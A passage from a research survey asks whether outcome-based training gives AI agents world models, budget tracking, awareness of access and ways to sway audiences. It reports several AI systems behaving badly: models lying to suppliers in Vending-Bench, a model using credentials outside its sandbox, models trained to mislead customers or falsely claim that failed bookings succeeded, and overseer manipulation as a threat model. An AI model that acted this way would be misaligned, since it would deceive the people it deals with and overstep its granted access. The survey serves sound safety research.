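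The paper has a similar test for influence. If a path runs from the decision through a variable to the score, the diagram admits an *instrumental control incentive*, meaning that the agent may gain reward by changing that variable. The diagram above contains no such path through the grader's taste. But if the agent also writes a cover note that the grader reads before scoring, the decision affects the grader's impression, which affects the score, so the agent may gain by changing that impression. *Agent Incentives* uses this kind of incentive to interpret the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced system would manipulate its human overseer.

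One remedy in the paper is to change what the designer rewards. A system that recommends posts can get more clicks by shifting its users' opinions. If its reward is instead the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences, shifting their opinions does not increase the reward. This works only if the separate model accurately predicts what the original users would do and is unaffected by the changes that the recommendations caused. Some response incentives are desirable, such as one on a shutdown button, which a designer would want so that the agent stops when someone presses it.

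A fixed rule is still enough to satisfy a response incentive. For example, a policy that reads the bank statement and looks up the right purchase in a table can be optimal in this diagram. Only a more demanding standard of success requires an agent to contain a model.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals contains a world model, however its designers built or trained it. This result limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behavior doesn't need such models because an agent can keep consulting the world itself.

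The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. In each state, each action has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. The agent sees the current state and can eventually reach any state from any other.

A simple goal is to be in a certain state, and possibly to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a set of alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer. The *goal depth* $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent may have to complete in order.

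The agent's failure rate $\delta$ measures how far it may fall short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth up to $n$, it must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as that policy. If the best policy reaches a goal 60 percent of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ reaches it at least 54 percent of the time.

Let $p$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that anyone who can observe the agent's choices under different goals can compute an estimate $\hat p$ that satisfies

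$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound at $n = 5$ is $\sqrt{0.5/3.6}$, or about 0.37, so the estimate could fall anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. At $n = 51$ the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/45}$, or about 0.105, which narrows the range to between 0.39 and 0.61. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take a goal depth of more than 5,500. The agent does not have to be very reliable, though. One that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy reaches the same bound of 0.105 at a depth of 451.

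The proof obtains $p$ by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a supplier delivers on time 70 percent of the time, and the agent's goal is either to press button A and then have at most $k$ of ten orders arrive on time, or to press button B and then have more than $k$ arrive on time. The agent can't speed up the deliveries, so it can only pick the likelier alternative and keep ordering. At $k = 6$, the chance of success is 35 percent with A and 65 percent with B, so a perfect agent presses B. At $k = 7$, A's chance rises to 62 percent, so the agent presses A. The switch at seven out of ten reveals the supplier's reliability.

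An imperfect agent can switch at the wrong point, but its error is limited. With $\delta = 0.1$ it still has to switch at 7, because every other choice falls too far short of the best one. With $\delta = 0.5$ it may switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8. Each order counts as two sub-goals (placing it and seeing the result), and pressing the button adds one more, so ten orders make a depth of 21. The experimenter needs only the agent's first action under each goal and doesn't have to look inside the network.

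Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goal depths up to 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant that the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from the random steps, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover a model already known to be there, not whether training on reward produces one.

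### Immediate goals, random choices and hidden states

The bound becomes useless at $n = 1$, where the denominator is zero. A second theorem in the same paper covers agents that pursue only goals they must reach with their next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If every supplier is equally reliable, choosing any of them is optimal, whether they deliver on time 1 percent of the time or 99 percent. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can't rule out such a world, so even a perfect record on immediate goals puts no limit on what $p$ could be.

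The original theorem also assumes an agent that never chooses at random and sees the whole state. Language-model agents usually satisfy neither assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both, but its bound is weaker and it requires $\delta$ to be below one half. This requirement makes sense because an agent that flips a coin between A and B, then pursues its choice as well as possible, always succeeds at least half as often as the best policy while knowing nothing about the supplier. For $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the new bound at depth 51 is about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for the original. At depth 5, the new bound exceeds 1, so it excludes nothing.

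The result extends to hidden states, even if the agent sees the same thing in every state. None of the goals has a deadline, so an agent that acts at random will eventually place all the orders, and the only decision that takes any knowledge is which button to press first. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for delay might make the result false. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the hidden probabilities. An agent that is good at getting high marks from a supervisor therefore doesn't necessarily have an accurate model of the supervisor's private opinion.

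Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions, similar to those in Richens and colleagues' experiment, are enough. Suppose the agent can choose between a goal that requires the next delivery to be late and one that requires the next three to be on time. With the 70 percent supplier, the late delivery has a 30 percent chance and the run of three a 34 percent chance, so a perfect agent picks the run. If the run is extended to four, its chance falls to 24 percent and the agent picks the late delivery. These two choices already place $p$ between 0.68 and 0.72. The theorem therefore depends only on goals that involve the transition in question, not on an agent that can handle every conceivable goal.

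### Budgets and overseers under the theorem

An agent that runs a shop for profit has one goal, whereas the theorem is about agents with many. Richens and colleagues note that recovering the environment's probabilities in full requires the best policy for several goals. A policy trained only for profit shows which actions are more profitable, and these can be the same in very different environments. Goal depth also measures the number of sub-goals rather than the time they take, so "eventually have $10,000 in the bank" has a depth of 1 even if it takes a year. The first theorem gives no bound at that depth and the second covers only the next step, so neither settles the case of a single distant goal. Training on long episodes with an outcome reward isn't enough by itself for the theorem to apply. The training would have to make the agent competent at a range of multi-step goals in the same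 environment, which premise 5 assumes with the phrase "enough varied tasks".

The proof also assumes that every state can lead to every other, which fits budgets poorly. Many of the outcomes that make money worth tracking are permanent, including bankruptcy, a banned account or the forced closure in the shop that Shi and colleagues built. An agent may well need to predict these outcomes, but this proof doesn't show that it does, because it relies on the agent always being able to come back and try again.

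The theorem covers overseers only if they are part of the environment and the agent's goals involve them. A script that adds up the profit after day 60 isn't part of any state the agent visits. A supervisor who reads drafts during the task and can withdraw access could be part of the state, but for the theorem to apply, the agent would also have to be good at goals such as getting three out of five drafts approved. If the agent is competent only at goals about stock and deliveries, the proof recovers the probabilities for stock and deliveries but nothing about the supervisor.

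The agent may also model rare events inaccurately. Suppose an action triggers an audit with probability 0.001. At $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound on the error is about 0.007, seven times that probability. An agent that treats audits as impossible can meet the theorem's conditions. This leaves a gap in the argument about overseers, since inspections and shutdowns are likely to be rare during training.

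Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains the information, but they state that this does not establish how the agent uses it. An enormous table with the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, because anyone could work out $p$ from the table. An agent that consults such a table isn't planning in any ordinary sense. They also criticize the good regulator theorem of 1970, which was supposed to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. The "model" in that theorem is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and it can assign the same action to all of them.

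### Planning inside a Sokoban player

Finding out whether a network plans requires looking inside it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from reward over 250 million moves, without any text. It is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting what will happen in the game, but it has some memory and runs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

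The researchers guessed that a planning network would keep track of two things for each square: the direction, if any, from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the player will next push a box off it. They then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict such facts from a network's internal activity. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for one square. These probes predicted the future moves far better than similar probes given the board itself, so the network had already done most of the computation needed to predict them.

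Other observations make it less likely that the network's future moves are predictable only because it has good habits. When the researchers drew the decoded moves as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles the network first laid out a short route, then replaced it with a longer one when the short one turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the probes' predictions became more accurate with each round of computation, as they should if the network was still improving its plan. However, the evidence that the network evaluates its plans is mostly individual examples, and the arrows don't show how it rejects a bad route.

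The strongest evidence comes from changing the network's plan directly. For each of two experiments, the researchers made 200 puzzles by rotating and mirroring 25 layouts, each with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers altered its internal activity to represent the short route as unused and the first step of the long one as planned. The network then solved 90 to 99 percent of the puzzles about the player's path by the long route, and 56 to 81 percent of those about a box's path, depending on the layer altered. Random changes of a similar size also worked in about 30 percent of the player-path puzzles, with wide variation, so some of the success may come from disturbing the network. In the layer where the box intervention worked best, random changes succeeded only 4 percent of the time.

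Bush and colleagues also followed the network through the first 50 million moves of training. The better their probes could read planned moves from a checkpoint, the more extra puzzles that checkpoint solved when given time to think before moving.

Reward alone produced something close to a model of effects for boxes and walls, and the network used it to choose its moves. Training took 250 million moves on a tiny board, which is consistent with the last section's argument that outcome rewards build new knowledge slowly. No company could give an agent that much practice with real suppliers. The network's internal layout also matches the board square for square, which probably made this kind of plan easier to learn. The paper reports similar evidence from a different kind of network in Sokoban and from a small version of Pac-Man. It leaves open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan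 in an ordinary environment.

Researchers have also probed other game-playing systems, but they have mostly tested only whether a network represents a particular concept. Bush and colleagues single out a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues, which found signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing network but didn't investigate planning more broadly. Finding a concept doesn't establish planning, because a network can represent the position on a board without predicting how a move will change it. An agent could likewise represent "three credits left" and still be following a fixed rule.

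### Carlsmith's caution

Carlsmith warns that people have often been wrong when they claimed a task needs some human-like capability. People once regarded chess as a test of general intelligence, and then programs beat the world's best players by searching through huge numbers of positions. It is easy to make the same mistake about running a business. Human managers use a broad understanding of people and money, but a machine might do the job another way. In the wholesaler simulation, one fixed rule was enough to beat the best language model.

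Richens and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they specify what the agent can achieve and prove what information its policy must contain, in whatever form, rather than arguing from how people do things. But the further claim that a profitable shop agent must have that range of abilities is the kind Carlsmith distrusts, and it needs to be supported by evidence about shops.

The Sokoban result gives his warning less support than chess does. Researchers were already using Sokoban to study planning, and a network with no built-in planner learned to plan. Its method differed from the planning algorithms that designers commonly build into such systems. Still, one network that plans doesn't prove that Sokoban requires planning.

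The warning seems most persuasive for a narrow job under stable conditions, where a few good rules can earn nearly all the reward. It is less persuasive for an agent that must handle new prices, a different budget and an unfamiliar supervisor without being retrained, because each change can break a rule that used to work. Such an agent would probably need to predict how its actions affect its credits and its chances of approval. It could still predict these well without knowing what would happen if it tried to stop its operators from turning it off, which is one of the two questions Carlsmith uses to test for strategic awareness.

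## Budgets, time and access

An agent's money, deadline and passwords can all determine whether a task succeeds, but outcome-based reward favors learning different things about each.

An agent has limited money, tokens, tool calls and time. It does better if it knows how much of each is left, and better still if it can estimate how much the remaining work will take. An agent with three credits left can finish if it needs only one more search, but not if it has just started the task.

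Someone can grant, refuse or revoke an agent's access, but access doesn't run out as time or a budget does. The agent does better if it knows which actions will work and who could grant access to the others. Outcome-based reward always favors knowing whether a credential works, but it favors knowing whether the agent has permission to use that credential only if unauthorized use affects the score, for example because somebody notices and ends the episode.

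An agent may also be able to get more of a resource, such as a larger credit line or extra searches. It then helps to know who controls the supply, what the agent must give up to get more, and whether the benefit will arrive before the episode ends.

An agent can track its balance without representing any way to increase it. Suppose a research agent needs to find one source, and each search uses one credit and has a 30 percent chance of finding it. With three credits left, the agent succeeds 66 percent of the time. It could also use one credit to email the administrator for more, which brings ten credits half the time. Sending the email first raises its chance of success to 75 percent. A policy that tracks only its balance might spend its three credits sensibly on searches and never send the email.

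Sending the email is also weak evidence, because with these odds it is the best first move at any balance, so training could produce a habit of always asking. To distinguish this habit from planning, one could tell the agent that the administrator now refuses nine requests in ten. Emailing first would then lower its chance of success to 56 percent, and an agent that chooses by predicting how the email will affect its balance would stop sending it. That would be a small part of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, since the agent would be planning with a model of the effects of gaining a resource.

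### Training under a limit

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after training, so its results are direct evidence about the effects of training pressure. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent handles everyday requests by writing Python code that operates simulated apps. Each attempt had a budget of steps, tokens or API calls (requests to the apps). The prompt included the total budget, and the environment showed the remaining amount after every turn. In most versions of the training, the agent could exceed the budget and continue.

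Even with a generous budget of 36 steps, the larger untrained model finished only 37 percent of tasks within budget, and the smaller one 19 percent. Lamb and colleagues then trained copies with different rewards. One copy received a reward of 1 for solving a task and 0 for failing, regardless of how much it spent. It solved more tasks within budget than the untrained model and adjusted its spending to the difficulty of the task, but it spent about the same amount whether the stated budget was small or large.

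Another copy received a reward of 1 only if it solved the task within budget. It generally used more steps and tokens when it had more of them. A block of code counts as one step however many API calls it contains, so an agent can save steps by putting several calls in one block. The 9-billion-parameter model trained this way did this more when steps were scarce, making about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The copy trained on success alone made about one call per step at every budget, although its prompt contained the same advice to combine calls. With a budget of 15, it made 1.03 calls per step, compared with 1.45 for the untrained model. These averages include only attempts that stayed within budget, so they don't cover exactly the same tasks for each model.

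This is good evidence that, for budgets, training favors tracking whatever raises reward (premise 4). The copies saw the same information and learned by the same algorithm, but only the one whose reward depended on the budget learned to adapt to it. This also shows that a multi-step task with an outcome reward and a visible budget isn't enough to produce this adaptation unless the result depends on the budget.

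In this experiment, the designers wrote that dependence into the reward. In a real business, running out of money has the same effect because it halts operations. Lamb and colleagues also tested a version like this, in which the environment stopped the agent when its budget ran out. Both versions rewarded only success within budget, but agents trained with the cutoff did worse. Across eight experiments, their rate of success within budget averaged 7.56 percentage points below the best method's, compared with 3.33 points for agents that could overspend but got no reward if they did. Lamb and colleagues attribute this to the cutoff removing actions past the limit from the training data, so training can't penalize them.

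A tougher penalty didn't improve success either. When the reward deducted a full point for overspending, the agent kept to its budget more reliably than under most other rewards, but it trailed the best method by an average of 6 points. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the agent may have become hesitant near the limit.

API call budgets had a weaker effect. The trained models used many more calls on hard tasks, but their use changed little with the stated allowance. An agent can save steps by combining calls, but this doesn't reduce the number of calls, many of which are necessary. If the best plan is nearly the same with 15 calls as with 25, premise 3 (that the best action varies with the resource) mostly fails, and the model can learn little from the reward about adapting to the budget.

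Researchers have also trained models to keep a single answer within a token budget. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) inserts markers into the text as the model writes to show how much of the budget is left. It trains the model first on examples, then with GRPO, using a reward that penalizes overshooting the budget more than undershooting it. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) sets an exact token target, gives the most reward for hitting it, and lowers the target as training goes on. That reward favors controlling length. An agent that finishes early gains nothing from the tokens it saved, so training does little to teach it how else it could use them.

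Success under a limit doesn't by itself show that a model tracks the limit. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on simple science experiments in a text world, with 15 steps per episode and a reward for the final result. Its success rate rose from 3.9 to 28.9 percent. The model may have learned to ration its steps, or it may just have learned how to do the experiments. Varying the step limit and telling the model what it is would help distinguish these explanations.

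### Would a simple rule be enough?

A rule such as "combine more calls when the stated budget is small" could explain most of what Lamb and colleagues found, and the prompt recommends combining calls. To follow such a rule, the model needs to judge how hard a task is, but it doesn't need to predict how each action will change its remaining budget. Some of the trained models' written reasoning contains explicit budget plans, which suggests they do more than follow a rule, but these are selected examples.

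The tests on new conditions don't settle this. The 9-billion-parameter model trained on budgets of 10 to 29 steps and kept its advantage on budgets of 4 to 36, but a model following a rule that adjusts smoothly to the stated budget would too. The policies also remained better at staying within budget on ASTRA, a benchmark of 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios they had never trained on. ASTRA has different tools and tasks, but the researchers kept the Python interface and the same paragraph about step budgets, so a rule learned in AppWorld would still apply.

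An unfamiliar resource would be a harder test. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate policy for each resource and didn't test any policy on a different one. A test could give a policy trained with a step budget a limit on API calls instead, without advice on how to use fewer. If the policy had only learned to combine calls into single steps, it would keep doing so and make just as many calls. If it could predict how many calls its actions would use, it would drop unnecessary ones, such as looking up the same documentation twice.

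Correctly forecasting when a resource will run out would also be evidence that a model has learned more than a rule. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in five frontier models that were already trained. They recorded a model's attempt at a task, replayed it up to each turn, and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible.

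Across four environments, every model underestimated how much budget it still needed more often than it overestimated it. On attempts that ended in failure, the models still mostly predicted that success was feasible after using 60 percent of the budget, and they predicted failure only in the last fifth. Models that completed more tasks weren't much better at forecasting, with a correlation of about 0.35.

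One part of the study compares the models' forecasts with a simple rule. The models managed stock in a simulated warehouse over 12 turns, with limits on cost, time and storage space. The rule assumes that spending continues at its average rate so far, so if an agent has spent $40,000 in four turns, the rule predicts another $80,000 over the remaining eight. The models usually forecast storage space more accurately than the rule did, especially early on, when the rule had little history to use. The results on cost were mixed. The models seem to have learned something about how stock fills a warehouse, although the comparison doesn't show whether they learned it from rewards or from text.

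Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these forecasts. Training on examples raised its accuracy at judging whether a task was feasible from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent. After further reinforcement learning, its predicted ranges contained the actual remaining resource use at most 47 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely. Because the training targeted the forecasts themselves, these results don't show that a reward for finishing tasks would also produce good forecasts.

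A reward for finishing tasks might even discourage a model from stopping when it predicts failure. When the researchers stopped attempts that the model had declared impossible, they cut the tokens used on failures by 28 to 64 percent, but the success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of those attempts would have worked. An agent rewarded only for success should therefore keep going unless the tokens count against its reward or are useful for something else.

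### Running a business for a year

It is hard to test early spending for later gain with a budget that can only shrink. Lamb and colleagues fix the total budget at the start and make every cost zero or more, so the agent can never replenish it. An agent running a business can replenish its budget, because buying stock lowers the bank balance today and may raise it next month.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. The run ends if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year, and the prompt includes this rule.

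The best averages in September 2026 were $15,515 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made $11,182, and its successor Opus 5.5 made only $9,235. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times as much as Astra. All of these tests use finished models, so they can't separate the effect of outcome rewards from that of pretraining or a larger network. A model that was only following the prompt would also try to maximize its balance.

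The failures have changed over time. In the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models often lost track of their situation. Typically, a model believed an order had arrived before it had, then got stuck in a loop or gave up on the business. These breakdowns came well after the model's context window had filled up, so running out of context doesn't directly explain them.

Later models more often went wrong in their purchasing. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on GPT-5.1, which trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one supplier before receiving the order details, then learned that the supplier had gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. In November 2026, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that Claude Fable 5.2 had come twelfth. The model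 suspected a test and recalled from the benchmark's paper how the simulation sets demand, but it placed only small orders, missing both wholesale prices and early purchases that would have been profitable.

Andon Labs finds that the top models work steadily all year and get low prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers, so they do well partly by improving the supply available to them. Some use dishonest means to get these prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for a discount, was refused, and then told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, which the competitor matched. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. But Astra made the most money and, according to Andon Labs, never lied, so high scores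 in this simulation don't seem to depend on deception.

Two of the experiments described earlier trained models on business results, but neither shows that rewarding profit teaches a model to invest early. Raghuvanshi and colleagues' training tasks may have been too short for new stock to pay for itself, and Bansal and colleagues trained for only four updates.

Suitable environments for a longer experiment already exist. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulated online shops, a supermarket and several vending businesses, all scored mainly on accumulated results. A comparison before and after training would benefit from other parties that behave the same way each time. *E-Commerce Bench* notes that language models write the suppliers' replies in Vending-Bench, so runs differ by chance, whereas YC-Bench simulates a year at a startup with clients that follow fixed rules.

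### Permissions and credentials

There is much less evidence on access. None of these training experiments varied an agent's permissions or credentials, so they provide no before-and-after evidence that outcome rewards teach a model to track access.

The closest match to a refused permission is a set of tasks that Yuan and colleagues used, in which the agent has no tool that can do what the user asks. Qwen3-8B's score on these tasks rose from 30 to 52 percent after reinforcement learning with GRPO. Its score on ordinary tasks in the same benchmark rose even more, from 35 to 66 percent, so the improvement may just reflect greater general competence. A missing tool is also simpler than a refused permission, because the agent has nobody to persuade and no rule to get around.

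Tests of finished models provide more evidence about whether they use access that nobody gave them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2.

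Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so a reward for solving them would have favored using those credentials. The later models used them far less often, which suggests that developers can counteract this pressure, although the figures don't show what changed in training. The figures also don't show that the later models are worse at detecting access, because a model that detects a credential and doesn't use it gets the same score as one that never detects it. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was in a test more often than earlier Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

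A direct experiment would put a working but unauthorized credential within the model's reach during training. One copy of the model would get reward for results alone, and another would lose reward for using the credential. Before and after training, researchers would separately measure whether each copy could identify what the credential unlocks and whether it used the credential.

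## Customers, voters and users whose choices are the reward

An agent can get someone to buy a product by describing it well, but it can't increase a bank balance that way. When the result is a purchase, a vote or a thumbs-up, the agent can earn the same reward by offering something the person wants or by changing what the person believes about the offer.

Take an agent that sells phone cases and gets a reward of 1 for each sale. An honest pitch sells to 40 percent of customers. A pitch that falsely calls the case waterproof sells to 60 percent of trusting customers, but to only 20 percent of careful ones, who check the specifications and leave. The share of customers who buy then depends on the mix:

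| Trusting customers | Always honest | Always misleading | Misleading only to trusting customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 48% | 54% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 2% | 40% | 20.8% | 40.4% |

If 70 percent of customers are trusting and the agent can't tell who they are, misleading everyone raises sales from 40 to 48 percent. Explaining more clearly which phones the case fits might also raise sales to 48 percent. Both changes earn the same reward, so training reinforces whichever one the agent happens to try. An agent that can recognize careful customers gains another six percentage points by being honest with them, which is the value of knowing who they are. If only 2 percent of customers are trusting, such an agent still gets the most reward by misleading them and being honest with everyone else, which raises sales by 0.4 points.

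A longer episode can change this. If half of the trusting buyers return the case and each return cancels the reward, the misleading pitch earns only 30 percent from them, less than the honest one. But the returns must arrive before the episode ends, and a customer who never gets the phone wet has no reason to send the case back.

### Does the pitch change with the listener?

An agent that misleads every customer has learned a style that earned reward because of who the customers were during training, but it needs no information about a particular customer to use that style. To mislead only trusting customers, an agent has to pick up something about the person it is talking to. One can test which kind of agent training has produced by keeping the product the same, changing the customer, and checking whether the pitch changes.

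This test is informative only if the agent can see some sign of who is listening. As with budgets, the agent can pass by following a fixed rule, such as making false claims to anyone who writes in capital letters. If it changed course when a customer who had seemed trusting began asking for proof, that would be better evidence that it models the listener.

### Competing for simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon listings for electronics, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou prompted them to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing. The "bargain" in the title is giving up alignment for competitive success. The paper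 is on the 2026 program of ICML, a major machine learning conference.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes two messages from the same source and is trained to reproduce the one that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. The other message is discarded, so unlike the policy gradient, this method never directly makes a losing message less likely. *Text feedback* also trains the model to predict what all 20 characters thought of the two messages, which El and Zou hoped would teach it which parts of a pitch worked.

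El and Zou used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to judge the results. For sales pitches, the question was whether the text contained unfair or deceptive practices of the kind that US consumer law prohibits. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the listing didn't mention the material. For campaign statements and posts, "disinformation" meant any number or statistic missing from the source. That definition includes harmless figures and excludes false claims that contain no figures. Other questions covered populist language and encouragement of unsafe behavior. El and Zou checked 20 verdicts on each question by hand, and their own verdicts matched GPT-4o's 80 to 90 percent of the time.

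According to the abstract, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent increase in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The gains in sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above an even split in contests with the untrained model, so "6.3 percent more sales" means the trained model's pitch won 56.3 percent of the time. Total sales could not rise, because every simulated shopper had to buy one of two products.

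The abstract's pairs for sales and elections also combine results from different models or training methods, so the table below keeps each trained model's results together. "Flagged" means misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model and training | Contests won | Flagged before → after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | +5.7% |
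| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

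The 14 percent increase in deceptive marketing is about three more deceptive pitches per thousand, and it could easily be noise. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times. It flagged 1.76, 2.54 and 2.54 percent of the untrained model's pitches, and 2.73, 2.54 and 2.54 percent of the trained model's. The increase in invented figures in Qwen's posts is much clearer. Across three rounds of judging, GPT-4o flagged between 1.56 and 1.76 percent of the posts before training and between 4.69 and 4.89 percent after.

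In the comments on Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, one reader mocked the "spurious precision" of the 188.6 percent figure, and another asked whether such estimates are ever that precise. Neither discussed the method, but their complaint is fair for the sales figure, at least.

Deception also seems to explain little of the trained models' success. Even if all three extra misleading pitches per thousand won, they would account for only 0.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point lead. Unless GPT-4o missed a great many false claims, most of the lead came from other changes in the writing. A test with people supports the same conclusion. El and Zou showed 38 participants pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 percent). At the measured rate, only about one of the 49 trained pitches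 would have been misleading, so this preference doesn't show that participants fell for false claims.

Deception and success did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without winning more contests, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented figures.

The experiment doesn't show what competition contributed. Every message the models learned to reproduce had won a contest, so competition and selection by outcome always occurred together. Each contest was between two drafts by the same model, and neither was written in response to the other. To separate the two factors, researchers could have the audience rate messages one at a time and train a copy of the model on the highest-rated ones. Training another copy on randomly chosen drafts would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning alone.

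The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. On average, training again increased misrepresentation (by 18.0 percent) and populist language (by 19.3 percent), but it left election disinformation unchanged and slightly reduced encouragement of unsafe behavior. El and Zou suggest that exaggerated marketing and populism appeal to most people, while the other tactics may work only on readers with particular life experiences.

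They also note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications. Real shoppers can also buy nothing. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers' decisions with real purchase outcomes.

The trained models could not tailor their messages to the listener, because their prompts never described the audience. A model could not, for example, write one pitch for Dorothy and another for the washed-up actor. The majority's choice decided which message the model learned from, so training could teach it only a style that worked on most of the 20 audience members, and the study can't test for anything more.

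Text feedback comes closer to teaching a model of the audience, since it trains the model to predict readers' reactions, but the model isn't told which character is reacting. On average, models trained this way beat those trained by rejection fine-tuning by only 0.2 to 1.6 points, depending on the task. Even this advantage may be stylistic, because a simulated audience may prefer text that resembles its own. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini, the model that played the audience, to write the messages. With the original 20 characters, text feedback then did about two points worse than rejection fine-tuning in both tasks they tested, as one would expect if it helped mainly by teaching other models GPT-4o-mini's style.

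### Learning which users to mislead

A year earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which the model could see whom it was talking to, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the top-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The KTO algorithm, which needs only such labels, then made the model's replies in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and its replies in the thumbs-down conversations less likely.

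In one task, the model tried to book flights, hotels, restaurants or shows with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about whether the user should make the trip.

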